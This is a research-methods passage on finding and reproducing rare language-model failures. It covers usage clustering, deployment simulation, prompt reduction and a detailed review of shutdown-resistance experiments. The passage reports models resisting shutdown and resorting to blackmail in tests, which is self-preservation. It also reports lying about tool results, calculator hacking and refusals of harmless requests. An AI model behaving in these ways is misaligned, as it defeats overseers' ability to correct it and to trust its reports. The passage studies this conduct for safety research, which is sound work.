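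Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, can do the grouping (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as the task requested. Clio turns each summary into a list of numbers, groups similar lists, and has a model write a title and description for each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

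Groups like these can expose what a classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations for concerning content and compared its average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed, but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. An investigator who sampled only flagged conversations would have seen few of these translations.

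The choice of what to summarise strongly affects which mechanisms an investigator can find. All 2,000 false refunds involve the same task, so grouping by task would put A, B and C together. Summarising what the refund tool returned could separate out A, and summarising the customer's tone could do the same for C. The investigator therefore needs some idea of the possible causes before choosing the summaries, which loses part of the advantage of an open-ended search.

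Clio's output may also omit rare failures. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. A run on 100,000 refund-service conversations would include about 30 cases of C, so C would fall below that minimum even if Clio grouped every case correctly. Anthropic lifts these limits for safety investigations by authorised staff, but Tamkin and colleagues still say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours, because it only picks up patterns across many conversations.

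Anthropic has since combined clustering with a classifier. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They started with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A cheaper model screened out those that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger model graded the rest. The researchers then clustered conversations using descriptions of the behaviour rather than the topic. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common pattern was flattering agreement with what the user already believed. This pattern in the text could have several internal causes.

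The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it missed the rest at random, the measured rates are slightly low and the mix of patterns is about right. But if it missed 200 of the 2,000 false refunds and all 200 were cases of C, C's share would drop from 15% to under 6%. Grading a random sample of the screened-out conversations, and weighting any false refunds found there, would reveal this skew.

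### Matching failures with non-failures

A matched sample pairs each failure with a similar success, for example one from the same day, in the same language and of similar length. This helps show what sets the failures apart, because differences in day, language and length can't explain the result. The pairs can also be used as contrast prompts for studying the model's internals.

However, matching hides the effect of any variable used to match. If the investigator also matches the refund chats on tool errors, these errors will be equally common in both groups and will seem to make no difference, even though they trigger mechanism A.

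The investigator also can't estimate failure rates from a matched sample, because it is built to be half failures. Suppose a feature of the chat appears in 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. In the matched sample, 90% of the chats with that feature are failures. In the full logs, the feature would appear in 1,800 failures and 99,800 successes, so fewer than 2% of the chats with it would be failures. Liu describes a similar distortion in classifiers, which developers often train on data with extra violations added, so their scores are not real probabilities.

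### Searching adaptively for very rare failures

Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in a fixed sample of the logs. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest skewing the sample towards likely failures and correcting for the skew afterwards. An adaptive search goes further by using earlier results to choose where to look next.

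The logs record only one reply per prompt, so they would look much the same whether the 2,000 false refunds came from 2,000 chats that fail every time or from a million chats that each fail 0.2% of the time. For some prompts, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found harmful replies only after 10,000 or more attempts. It samples from a second model that is more likely to produce harm, then reweights the replies by how likely the original model was to write them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how to make such a model by steering its internal activity.

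*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, periodically moving sampling effort towards unfinished texts that appear more likely to end in the failure. This is an advantage for an investigator looking for a mechanism, because a steered model may produce the same reply by a different internal route. Reweighting the steered model's samples corrects for how often the reply would occur, but not for that difference.

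Either way, the search depends on someone's idea of a promising text, so it may find many versions of one mechanism and none of another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) raises a related objection to optimising prompts for a behaviour. The optimiser can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

Their own method forecasts rare failures from ordinary prompts. They measure how often each prompt produces the behaviour over repeated attempts, which they call its elicitation probability, $p$. They convert this to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches, then for large $n$ they assume

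$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger $n$. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 fails at least 0.1% of the time ($10^{-3}$), and one in 1,000 fails at least 1% of the time ($10^{-2}$). In base 10, $-\log p$ falls from 3 to 2, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is then $10^{-1.33}$, or about 4.6%, and for one in 100,000 it is about 13%.

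Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The 900 prompts also came from the same source as the 90,000, whereas real users change what they ask.

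This kind of forecast indicates whether a failure is likely to appear at scale, and the elicitation probabilities can be used to find logged prompts that nearly triggered it. But the forecast does not identify a mechanism. Because the line is based on just ten prompts, it may reflect only the mechanism they share.

### Duplicates, repeat users and time windows

All the formulas above assume that cases are independent, but many cases in logs are not. Tamkin and colleagues found a large group of conversations in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get explicit role-play from Claude. If an automated account sent the refund assistant the same message 400 times and it failed each time, all 400 conversations would count toward the monthly total, but the repeats would add little to a search for mechanisms. The investigator can study one copy and give it a weight of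 400.

Repeat users cause a milder version of this problem. If each user supplies $m$ failures and failures from the same user have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ failures are equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, 60 failures from 15 users, four each, with a correlation of 0.8, are equivalent to about 18 independent failures, just short of the 19 needed for a 95% chance of including at least one failure from a mechanism that causes 15% of them.

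The mechanism found also depends on whether the investigator samples conversations or single turns. A uniform sample of turns, like the one Williams and colleagues used, is 20 times as likely to include a given 40-turn conversation as a given two-turn one. In the refund case, the model might misread a tool error once and then repeat "your refund is on its way" in five later replies by copying itself. A sample of turns would mostly show the copying, which would not have happened without the misreading. Taking only the first failing turn from each conversation avoids this.

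The time window can also change the mix of mechanisms. If the refund tool broke down for two days in July, the logs from those days would contain many failures from mechanism A. Williams and colleagues chose a long window, which covers more situations, over a recent one, which is closer to current use, but later suspected that the recent one might have been better. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between models, though system prompt changes may explain some of this. An investigator should at least sample each week separately and check whether the mechanisms change.

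### Conversations missing from the logs

Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being sampled. Williams and colleagues sampled only from users who let their data be used for model improvement, and they left out temporary chats, employee traffic, and business and programming products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. A failure that occurs only when a user uploads a file would be absent from their sample, however large it was. Anthropic's published Clio results also exclude business customers.

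Suppose that 30% of the refund conversations are unavailable for reasons like these. If failures are equally common in those conversations, the remaining logs contain 1,400 of the 2,000 failures. If failures are three times as common there, the unavailable conversations contain another 1,800 on top of the 1,400 in the logs, and the investigator can't see most of the failures. The investigator can't tell from the logs alone which is the case, but can report how the conclusions would change under different assumptions, and can compare whatever records remain for the unavailable conversations, such as their length or number of tool errors, with those for the available ones.

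Outside investigators often have no private logs. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict how often newer models would misbehave, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is therefore a reasonable source for rough rates of common failures in ordinary chat, but it would be of little use for the refund failures, which depend on one company's tool.

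## Reproducing the failure in a shorter prompt or in full deployment conditions

Once the investigator has a failed conversation to study, the next step is to reproduce the failure. Suppose one of the false refund chats has 40 messages and 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The assistant also had a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, and a live connection to the refund tool. The investigator can try to rebuild all of this or look for a few lines of text that produce the same false confirmation.

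### Why investigators shorten a failing case

Short prompts take much less computation to study. Suppose the investigator wants to patch the activity at every token in each of a model's 60 layers, one at a time. This takes 720,000 runs for the full 12,000-token chat and 18,000 for a 300-token version. Each run on the short version also processes a fortieth of the text, so the short version takes roughly 1,600 times less computation overall.

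Some tools also work best on short inputs. Activation patching, for example, usually compares two prompts position by position, which is awkward for two long chats whose messages don't line up.

An investigator outside the company may have to use a shorter prompt, because a customer's screenshot won't show the system prompt or what the refund tool returned. Shortening the prompt is useful even with full access, because if 300 tokens still produce the failure, there are far fewer possible causes to consider.

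The risk is that a cut removes part of the cause:

| Element | Typical shortcut | What the refund case might lose |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Use the model without it | An instruction to reassure customers |
| Long history | Keep only the last message | The phrase that mechanism B copies, or the repeated demands behind C |
| Live tools | Paste in a successful result | The error that mechanism A misreads |
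| Memory | Start with a blank account | A saved note that someone promised this customer a refund |
| Sampling settings | Always take the most probable word | Failures that occur in a minority of runs |
| Other agents | Leave them out | A billing agent's misleading reply |

Sampling settings are easy to overlook. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and chat products usually pick a word at random according to those probabilities. If the wrong word, "confirmed", has a 40% probability and the right word, "failed", has 60%, the deployed assistant makes the mistake in 40% of runs. An investigator who always takes the most probable word, to make runs repeatable, would never see the mistake.

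Other agents are hard to restore in a rerun. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, a rerun of one agent's transcript can include the other agents' messages as fixed text, but those agents can no longer react to what the rerun agent does.

### Removing one element at a time

A careful investigator could shorten the refund chat like this:

1. Rerun the complete case 200 times and record the failure rate.
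2. Remove one element, leave everything else alone, and run the new version 200 times.
3. Put that element back before removing the next one.
4. Combine the cuts that made little difference, one after another, and compare each new version with the complete case.
5. Run the final short prompt another 200 times and use only those runs to report its rate.

Suppose the complete case fails in 40% of runs. The rate is 37% without the system prompt, 38% with only the last six messages, and 9% when a successful tool result replaces the error. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 5 percentage points, so neither cut made a detectable difference, but replacing the error clearly did. A true drop of 5 points would be easy to miss. Each version would need nearly 800 runs for such a drop to be twice the standard error.

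Reproducing the failure once is very weak evidence that a cut to the prompt was harmless. If the cut lowers the failure rate from 40% to 5%, 20 runs still have a 64% chance of producing at least one failure. An investigator who accepts any shortened prompt that fails once could easily remove most of the cause without noticing.

Small losses can also add up. If each of ten cuts lowers the failure rate by a tenth of its current value, the rate falls from 40% to 14%, though no single step looks alarming. Comparing every version with the complete case reveals the decline. The fresh runs at the end are necessary because an investigator who tries many versions tends to keep those that happened to fail unusually often.

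Removing elements one at a time can also miss a cause that is duplicated in the prompt. If the phrase "your refund is on its way" appears twice in the chat, the model can copy either instance, so deleting only one changes nothing. The combined cuts in step 4 would reveal this, though which instance remains depends on the order of the cuts.

### Automating the search

Software engineers have long automated this kind of search with *delta debugging*. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to trim the worked examples in prompts and credits Zeller and Hildebrandt with the standard algorithm, ddmin. The algorithm splits a failing input into pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input without that piece. It keeps any smaller version that still fails and repeats with finer pieces, stopping when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

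Later versions, which *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) reviews, use the structure of the input or estimate which parts the final result will need. Using the structure makes sense for a chat too, because removing whole messages before individual sentences leaves text that still reads like a conversation.

Two of ddmin's assumptions fit language models poorly. It needs a yes-or-no result from each test, so the investigator has to choose a failure rate that counts as "still failing". As *SkillReducer* (2026) describes it, ddmin also assumes a monotone test, which here would mean that adding text to a failing prompt never stops the failure. But adding a sentence that tells the assistant to check the payment record might well stop it. So a long prompt can fail, a shorter version succeed, and a still shorter one fail again.

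### When the short prompt fails for another reason

Delta debugging preserves the failure but not necessarily its cause. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating programs from COBOL, points out that a test that only distinguishes failing from passing doesn't check why an input fails. Its system therefore tries to repair the program using the full input first and reduces the input only in the last round, because early reduction can lead to overly specific fixes.

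*DDOR* (2026) studies models that refuse harmless requests, using delta debugging to find the smallest fragment of a prompt that triggers a refusal. In its running example, one of the refused prompts asks for hoaxes or pranks in which no one gets hurt, and the search isolates the fragment "create misleading and convincing hoaxes". This is useful for finding trigger words, but the fragment leaves out the condition that no one gets hurt, so a model might have a better reason to refuse it than to refuse the original request.

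In the refund case, suppose the chat contains both a tool error and an insistent customer, and the model fails because it misreads the error. The investigator has no access to the tool and deletes its output. With nothing to check the customer's claim against, the model now gives in to the pressure, and the rate happens to be about the same. Making the same edits to each version could expose the switch:

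| Version | Unedited | Tool error made unmistakable | Customer made patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chat | 40% | 6% | 38% |
| Short prompt with the tool output | 39% | 7% | 37% |
| Short prompt without the tool output | 41% | Not possible | 5% |

All three versions fail about equally often, but only the last one depends on the customer's tone. An investigator who traced a circuit on that version would probably find the parts of the model that respond to pressure, and might blame them for a failure that began with a tool error. Matching responses to two edits are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a matching failure rate, though they don't prove it. Researchers have used similar edits more extensively to decide between explanations for why some models resist shutdown.

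### Replaying real conversations

Instead of shortening the prompt, investigators can keep as much of the deployment as possible. Williams and colleagues call their version of this *deployment simulation*. They take conversations from an older model's traffic, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call, though one covers the model reasoning in writing that it is being tested.

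The resulting rates are forecasts of how the new model will behave after release. The researchers later check them by running the same graders on the released model's real traffic. They analysed 1.3 million conversations, not counting regenerated replies. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and were used largely to check forecasts.

The method regenerates one reply at a time, so it may miss failures that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, using several turns did not improve the forecasts much. When investigating a single incident, the prefix should end before the first false confirmation, because the model may otherwise copy its own mistake.

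### Comparison with prompts that had already caused failures

OpenAI already had a set of test prompts from real use, called Challenging Prompts, which it had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. An investigator might build a set of incident prompts from known failures in a similar way. OpenAI states in its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on this kind of test are not representative of average traffic.

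Williams and colleagues compared how well deployment simulation and the Challenging Prompts predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They could make this comparison only for disallowed content. Across three releases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

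The gap is partly due to the scoring of ties. Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no reply failed under either the old or the new model, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score would be 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. But counting the ties as misses seems fair, because a test that can't detect a large change in a rare behaviour has a weakness. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the score was 20 against 16.

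Studying only known failures can mislead an investigator about whether a failure has become more common. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. An investigator with only the selected prompts would have looked for the cause of an increase that didn't happen in real use.

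### No overall gain over assuming unchanged rates

A much simpler forecast, which assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one, did better than the Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this simple forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the researchers' later count of failures was under each forecast.

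These four categories, with rates per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the results were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, the category most like the false refunds. It did badly on fabricated facts, and the scoring gives common misbehaviours more influence. Leaving out fabricated facts would turn the average in the simulation's favour, while leaving out lying about tools would make the average much worse. The result depends so heavily on these two categories that the test neither establishes an overall advantage nor gives strong evidence that the method is useless.

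Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simple assumption that rates stay the same. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is encouraging for spotting large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

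OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to the full paper, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found errors in the figures for both baselines. After correction, the simulation still had a better average score than rate estimates based on the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

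The forecasts are still quite good as rough estimates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the largest errors were roughly ten times that. It says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Environment error and prefix error

The forecasts could be wrong because users asked GPT-5.4 different things from GPT-5.2, or because the simulation did not run the model as the real product did. Williams and colleagues separated these by also rerunning GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. If $r(X\to Y)$ is the rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ is the real rate for model $X$, then

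$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}$$

The left side is the error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the *environment error*, since the model and the source of the prefixes are the same and only how the model is run differs. The second is the *prefix error*, which comes from using an older model's conversations. A value of 1 means no error, and the two errors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

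The environment was the main source of the largest errors. If the environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as web searches. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The prefix error was at most a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. This means that when the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users, the behaviour appeared at most about 4 times per 100,000 replies instead of 35.

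Most of the failures did not reappear, even though the researchers had the right model and real conversations from its deployment. They suspect the main problem was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. An outsider who calls the model through a public interface could have a larger mismatch and no failure rate in production to compare with.

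The study measured how often behaviours occur and did not examine the models' internals, so anything it implies about mechanisms is an inference. If most of the failures disappear in a rerun, the rerun probably lacks something that usually contributes to them, and the few that remain may be an unusual mix. A rerun that matches the original failure rate is reassuring, but its failures could still come from different mechanisms, as in the refund chat without its tool output.

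### Prompts that look like tests

Shortening a prompt can add influences as well as remove them, because a model may treat a short, tidy prompt as a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of traditional tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

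Models also reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of cases in the tests designed to probe alignment, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. The researchers did not shorten real conversations to see when these rates began to rise. An investigator who can read the model's written reasoning can check whether the model mentions being tested more often with a shortened prompt than in the full case. If so, the short prompt may be producing behaviour that real users would rarely see.

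### Replacing live tools

Tools are the hardest part of a deployment to reproduce. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files or services that have since changed. Rerunning it on live systems could also cause damage. The refund assistant, for example, might issue refunds to actual customers.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Random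 guessing would give 50%.

That is a large improvement, though another judge might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Misbehaviour rates in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in real ones, which probably matters more to an investigator.

Giving the imitator the original session lets it repeat errors such as a brief service outage. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often cause misaligned behaviour. In the refund case, mechanism A would remain if the stand-in tool repeated the recorded error, but not if the tool always worked. The recording helps less when the model makes calls that the original session never made.

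### Public chats as a substitute for private logs

Outside investigators can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a dataset of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to let their chats be published. They picked 100,000 conversations at random and regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

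For most categories, the forecasts were within a factor of three of the real rates on average. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, but this is too unreliable to settle a close comparison. Old chats can still bring out new failures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the public WildChat dataset at a rate similar to that in deployment.

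WildChat is much less useful for studying failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user turns, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in the six categories most closely related to tools and long tasks, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. A false refund confirmation could fall under either of these two categories.

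Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full written reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues withheld it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error grew more in some categories. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which covered more models, the error for concealed uncertainty became about three times as large.

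Public chats do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). The judge may be biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

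One interpretation of this agreement, from Sheahan and Carroll, is that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. A model could then rank badly in both everyday chats and high-stakes tests because of those common failures, and neither ranking would help an investigator explain a rarer one.

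## Varying the prompt to decide between explanations: models that resist shutdown

In the refund example, editing the tool error and the customer's tone separately showed which one the failure depended on. Researchers have used the same approach on a real problem. Partway through a task, some language models interfere with the mechanism that is about to shut down the computer they run on. Researchers broadly agree that this happens but disagree about why, partly because they have tested different prompts.

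### Maths problems with a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, first reported the behaviour in 2025. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish describe more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models.

The test gives a model a list of simple maths problems, which it requests one at a time. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut the computer down. If the model allows the shutdown, it can't finish the list. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered more problems.

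In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) summarises how often the three most capable models resisted shutdown. Without any instruction to allow it, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that this applied even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when told that the instruction took priority over any other.

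An investigator who tested only GPT-5 might conclude that one sentence solves the problem, while one who tested only Grok 4 with the first two wordings might conclude that instructions hardly matter.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This surprised them, and it is the opposite of what OpenAI trains its models to do. Some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite being explicitly told not to.

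### The DeepMind team's follow-up

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro but measured compliance more strictly. The model counted as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem and so accepted the shutdown. Handing in its answers early counted as non-compliance. The team's rates are therefore not directly comparable with Palisade's.

The team began with Gemini's written reasoning. When Gemini disobeyed an instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also raised the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This question appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the instruction and in 89% of the much smaller number with it. The instruction seems to have changed the mix of failures as well as their number, so more than one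 mechanism may be involved.

The team suspected that Gemini did not know which instruction mattered more. If so, a clear order of priority should stop the resistance. The researchers rewrote the user's message to say that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that the way to do this was to keep requesting problems. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Complied immediately |
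|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, and the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The two versions with clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The team concluded that unclear priorities explain the behaviour in this test better than a survival drive does. They acknowledged that models might still mildly prefer to stay on, and that resistance could return in a modified test.

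The evidence that wording matters is very strong, but the rewritten message made two changes at once, stating the order of priority and explaining how to comply. Gemini had sometimes made no request because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept the shutdown. The strict measure would presumably count this as resistance, so part of the improvement may come from telling Gemini how to comply. The DeepMind team emphasises the order of priority, whereas Thorstad emphasises the explanation. Testing the message with only one of these changes would help to separate their effects.

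The text of the replacement warning also fits two interpretations. The team added it to provoke any survival drive, while Thorstad treats it as giving the model a reason for the shutdown.

### An independent replication

In a one-week project for BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, a participant repeated part of this work on o4-mini using Palisade's code. When the system prompt contained the instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%), compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, so the difference is not very informative.

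The participant then adapted the DeepMind team's prompts to Palisade's test, and resistance fell to zero in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This supports the finding that clearer prompts reduce resistance. But the participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the replication can't show which change mattered either.

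When the instruction was in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown fairly often. This weakens Thorstad's argument that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models, although his argument fits the rates he quotes. His other reasons for caution are stronger. This is a single study of a single task, and nothing in the task would cause significant harm.

### Why obeying a clearer instruction leaves the cause open

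Critics of the DeepMind team's conclusion point out that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A model might reason this way but give explicit instructions more weight, in which case a clear instruction would stop the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it.

A member of the team replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general drive that persists across tasks, and that the test gives no real evidence of a general drive. A critic answered that the risk is much the same if the model concludes that it should avoid shutdown every time it gets a new task. They disagree partly about which behaviour needs explaining.

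The right fix depends on whether developers can reliably set a model's priorities in plain language. If they can, a general rule might prevent most such failures. If they instead have to name each unwanted action in advance, they will miss the ones they didn't think of. The team accepts that its clarified prompt is not a general fix.

Others thought the original instruction was clear enough. One compared it to telling a student in a maths quiz to let someone take their pen, and found it strange that a model would resist. A team member thought an escape room was a better comparison, since a player might reasonably treat a voice announcing the end of the game as part of the puzzle.

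The experiments do count against some explanations. A survival drive could be strong enough to override clear instructions, or too weak to do so:

| Prompt change | Unclear priorities alone | Strong survival drive | Weak survival drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown takes precedence | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| Same, with replacement | Still none | Resistance continues or grows | Little or none |
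| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |

Resistance stopped in all three cases, which is good evidence against a strong drive in the models tested. But a weak drive would produce nearly the same behavior as unclear priorities, so these prompts can't distinguish between the two.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the probability $p$ of resistance depends on three influences:

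$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=T+S-C$$

Here $T$ is the pull of the unfinished task, $S$ is any preference for staying on, and $C$ is the force of the instruction to allow shutdown. Gemini's 16% rate of non-compliance under the basic instruction corresponds to a total of about −1.7. If a threat to wipe the model raised $S$ by 2, the rate would rise to about 58%, an easily noticed increase. But if the clearer instruction had already lowered the total to −10, the same threat would raise the rate only from about 0.005% to 0.03%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would still have roughly a 70% chance of showing no resistance.

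The DeepMind team added its threat only to the clearer instruction, although the basic instruction would have given a more sensitive test for a weak drive to stay on. In its 2025 work, Palisade took a prompt that still left room for resistance and added a warning that the model would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested with the warning. The rise could reflect a weak preference for staying on, or the models could have recognised a dramatic story and played along. Palisade thought the models probably saw the warning as fictional.

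One reader of Palisade's work suggested another explanation, that the models may act as if a hidden grader were scoring them because developers train them partly on automatically graded tasks. The reader rewrote the prompt as scoring rules that gave points for allowing shutdown once the notice appeared. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for a coding model, codex-mini. When the prompt also included a warning like Palisade's, o4-mini resisted twice in 100 runs and the other two never did.

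The o3 result is the most convincing of these, because the reader had refined the wording on two other models, o4-mini and codex-mini. But unclear priorities could explain the drop just as well, since scoring rules also make the priorities clear. A prompt that states the priorities plainly without mentioning scoring is a more useful comparison. When Palisade told codex-mini to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, the model still resisted in 47% of runs. Confusion about priorities therefore seems to explain less of codex-mini's resistance than of Gemini's.

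### Whether the prompts resemble real use

By 2026 the argument had moved to whether people could learn much about deployed systems from such tests. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on a Google DeepMind study published that March. The researchers attributed earlier findings of blackmail and similar behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without this language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and the researchers said companies almost never use it in their own prompts.

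An earlier result from Anthropic fits this poorly. Most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when it gave them no goal and told them that their replacement shared their goals. Anthropic could not say how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

Even if emphatic prompts raise the failure rate, they may not cause most real failures. Suppose one task in 1,000 includes emphatic language, and the model misbehaves in 50% of those tasks but in 0.1% of the others. A million tasks would produce 500 failures with the language and 999 without it. The language makes a failure 500 times as likely, but removing it would prevent only about a third of the failures.

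Unrealistic prompts are still useful for generating hypotheses. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that such prompts show that a behaviour is possible and which framings elicit it. To find out whether the same cause operates in deployment, the investigator has to make the corresponding edit to real failing conversations, keeping as much of the deployment context as possible.

### The peer-preservation study

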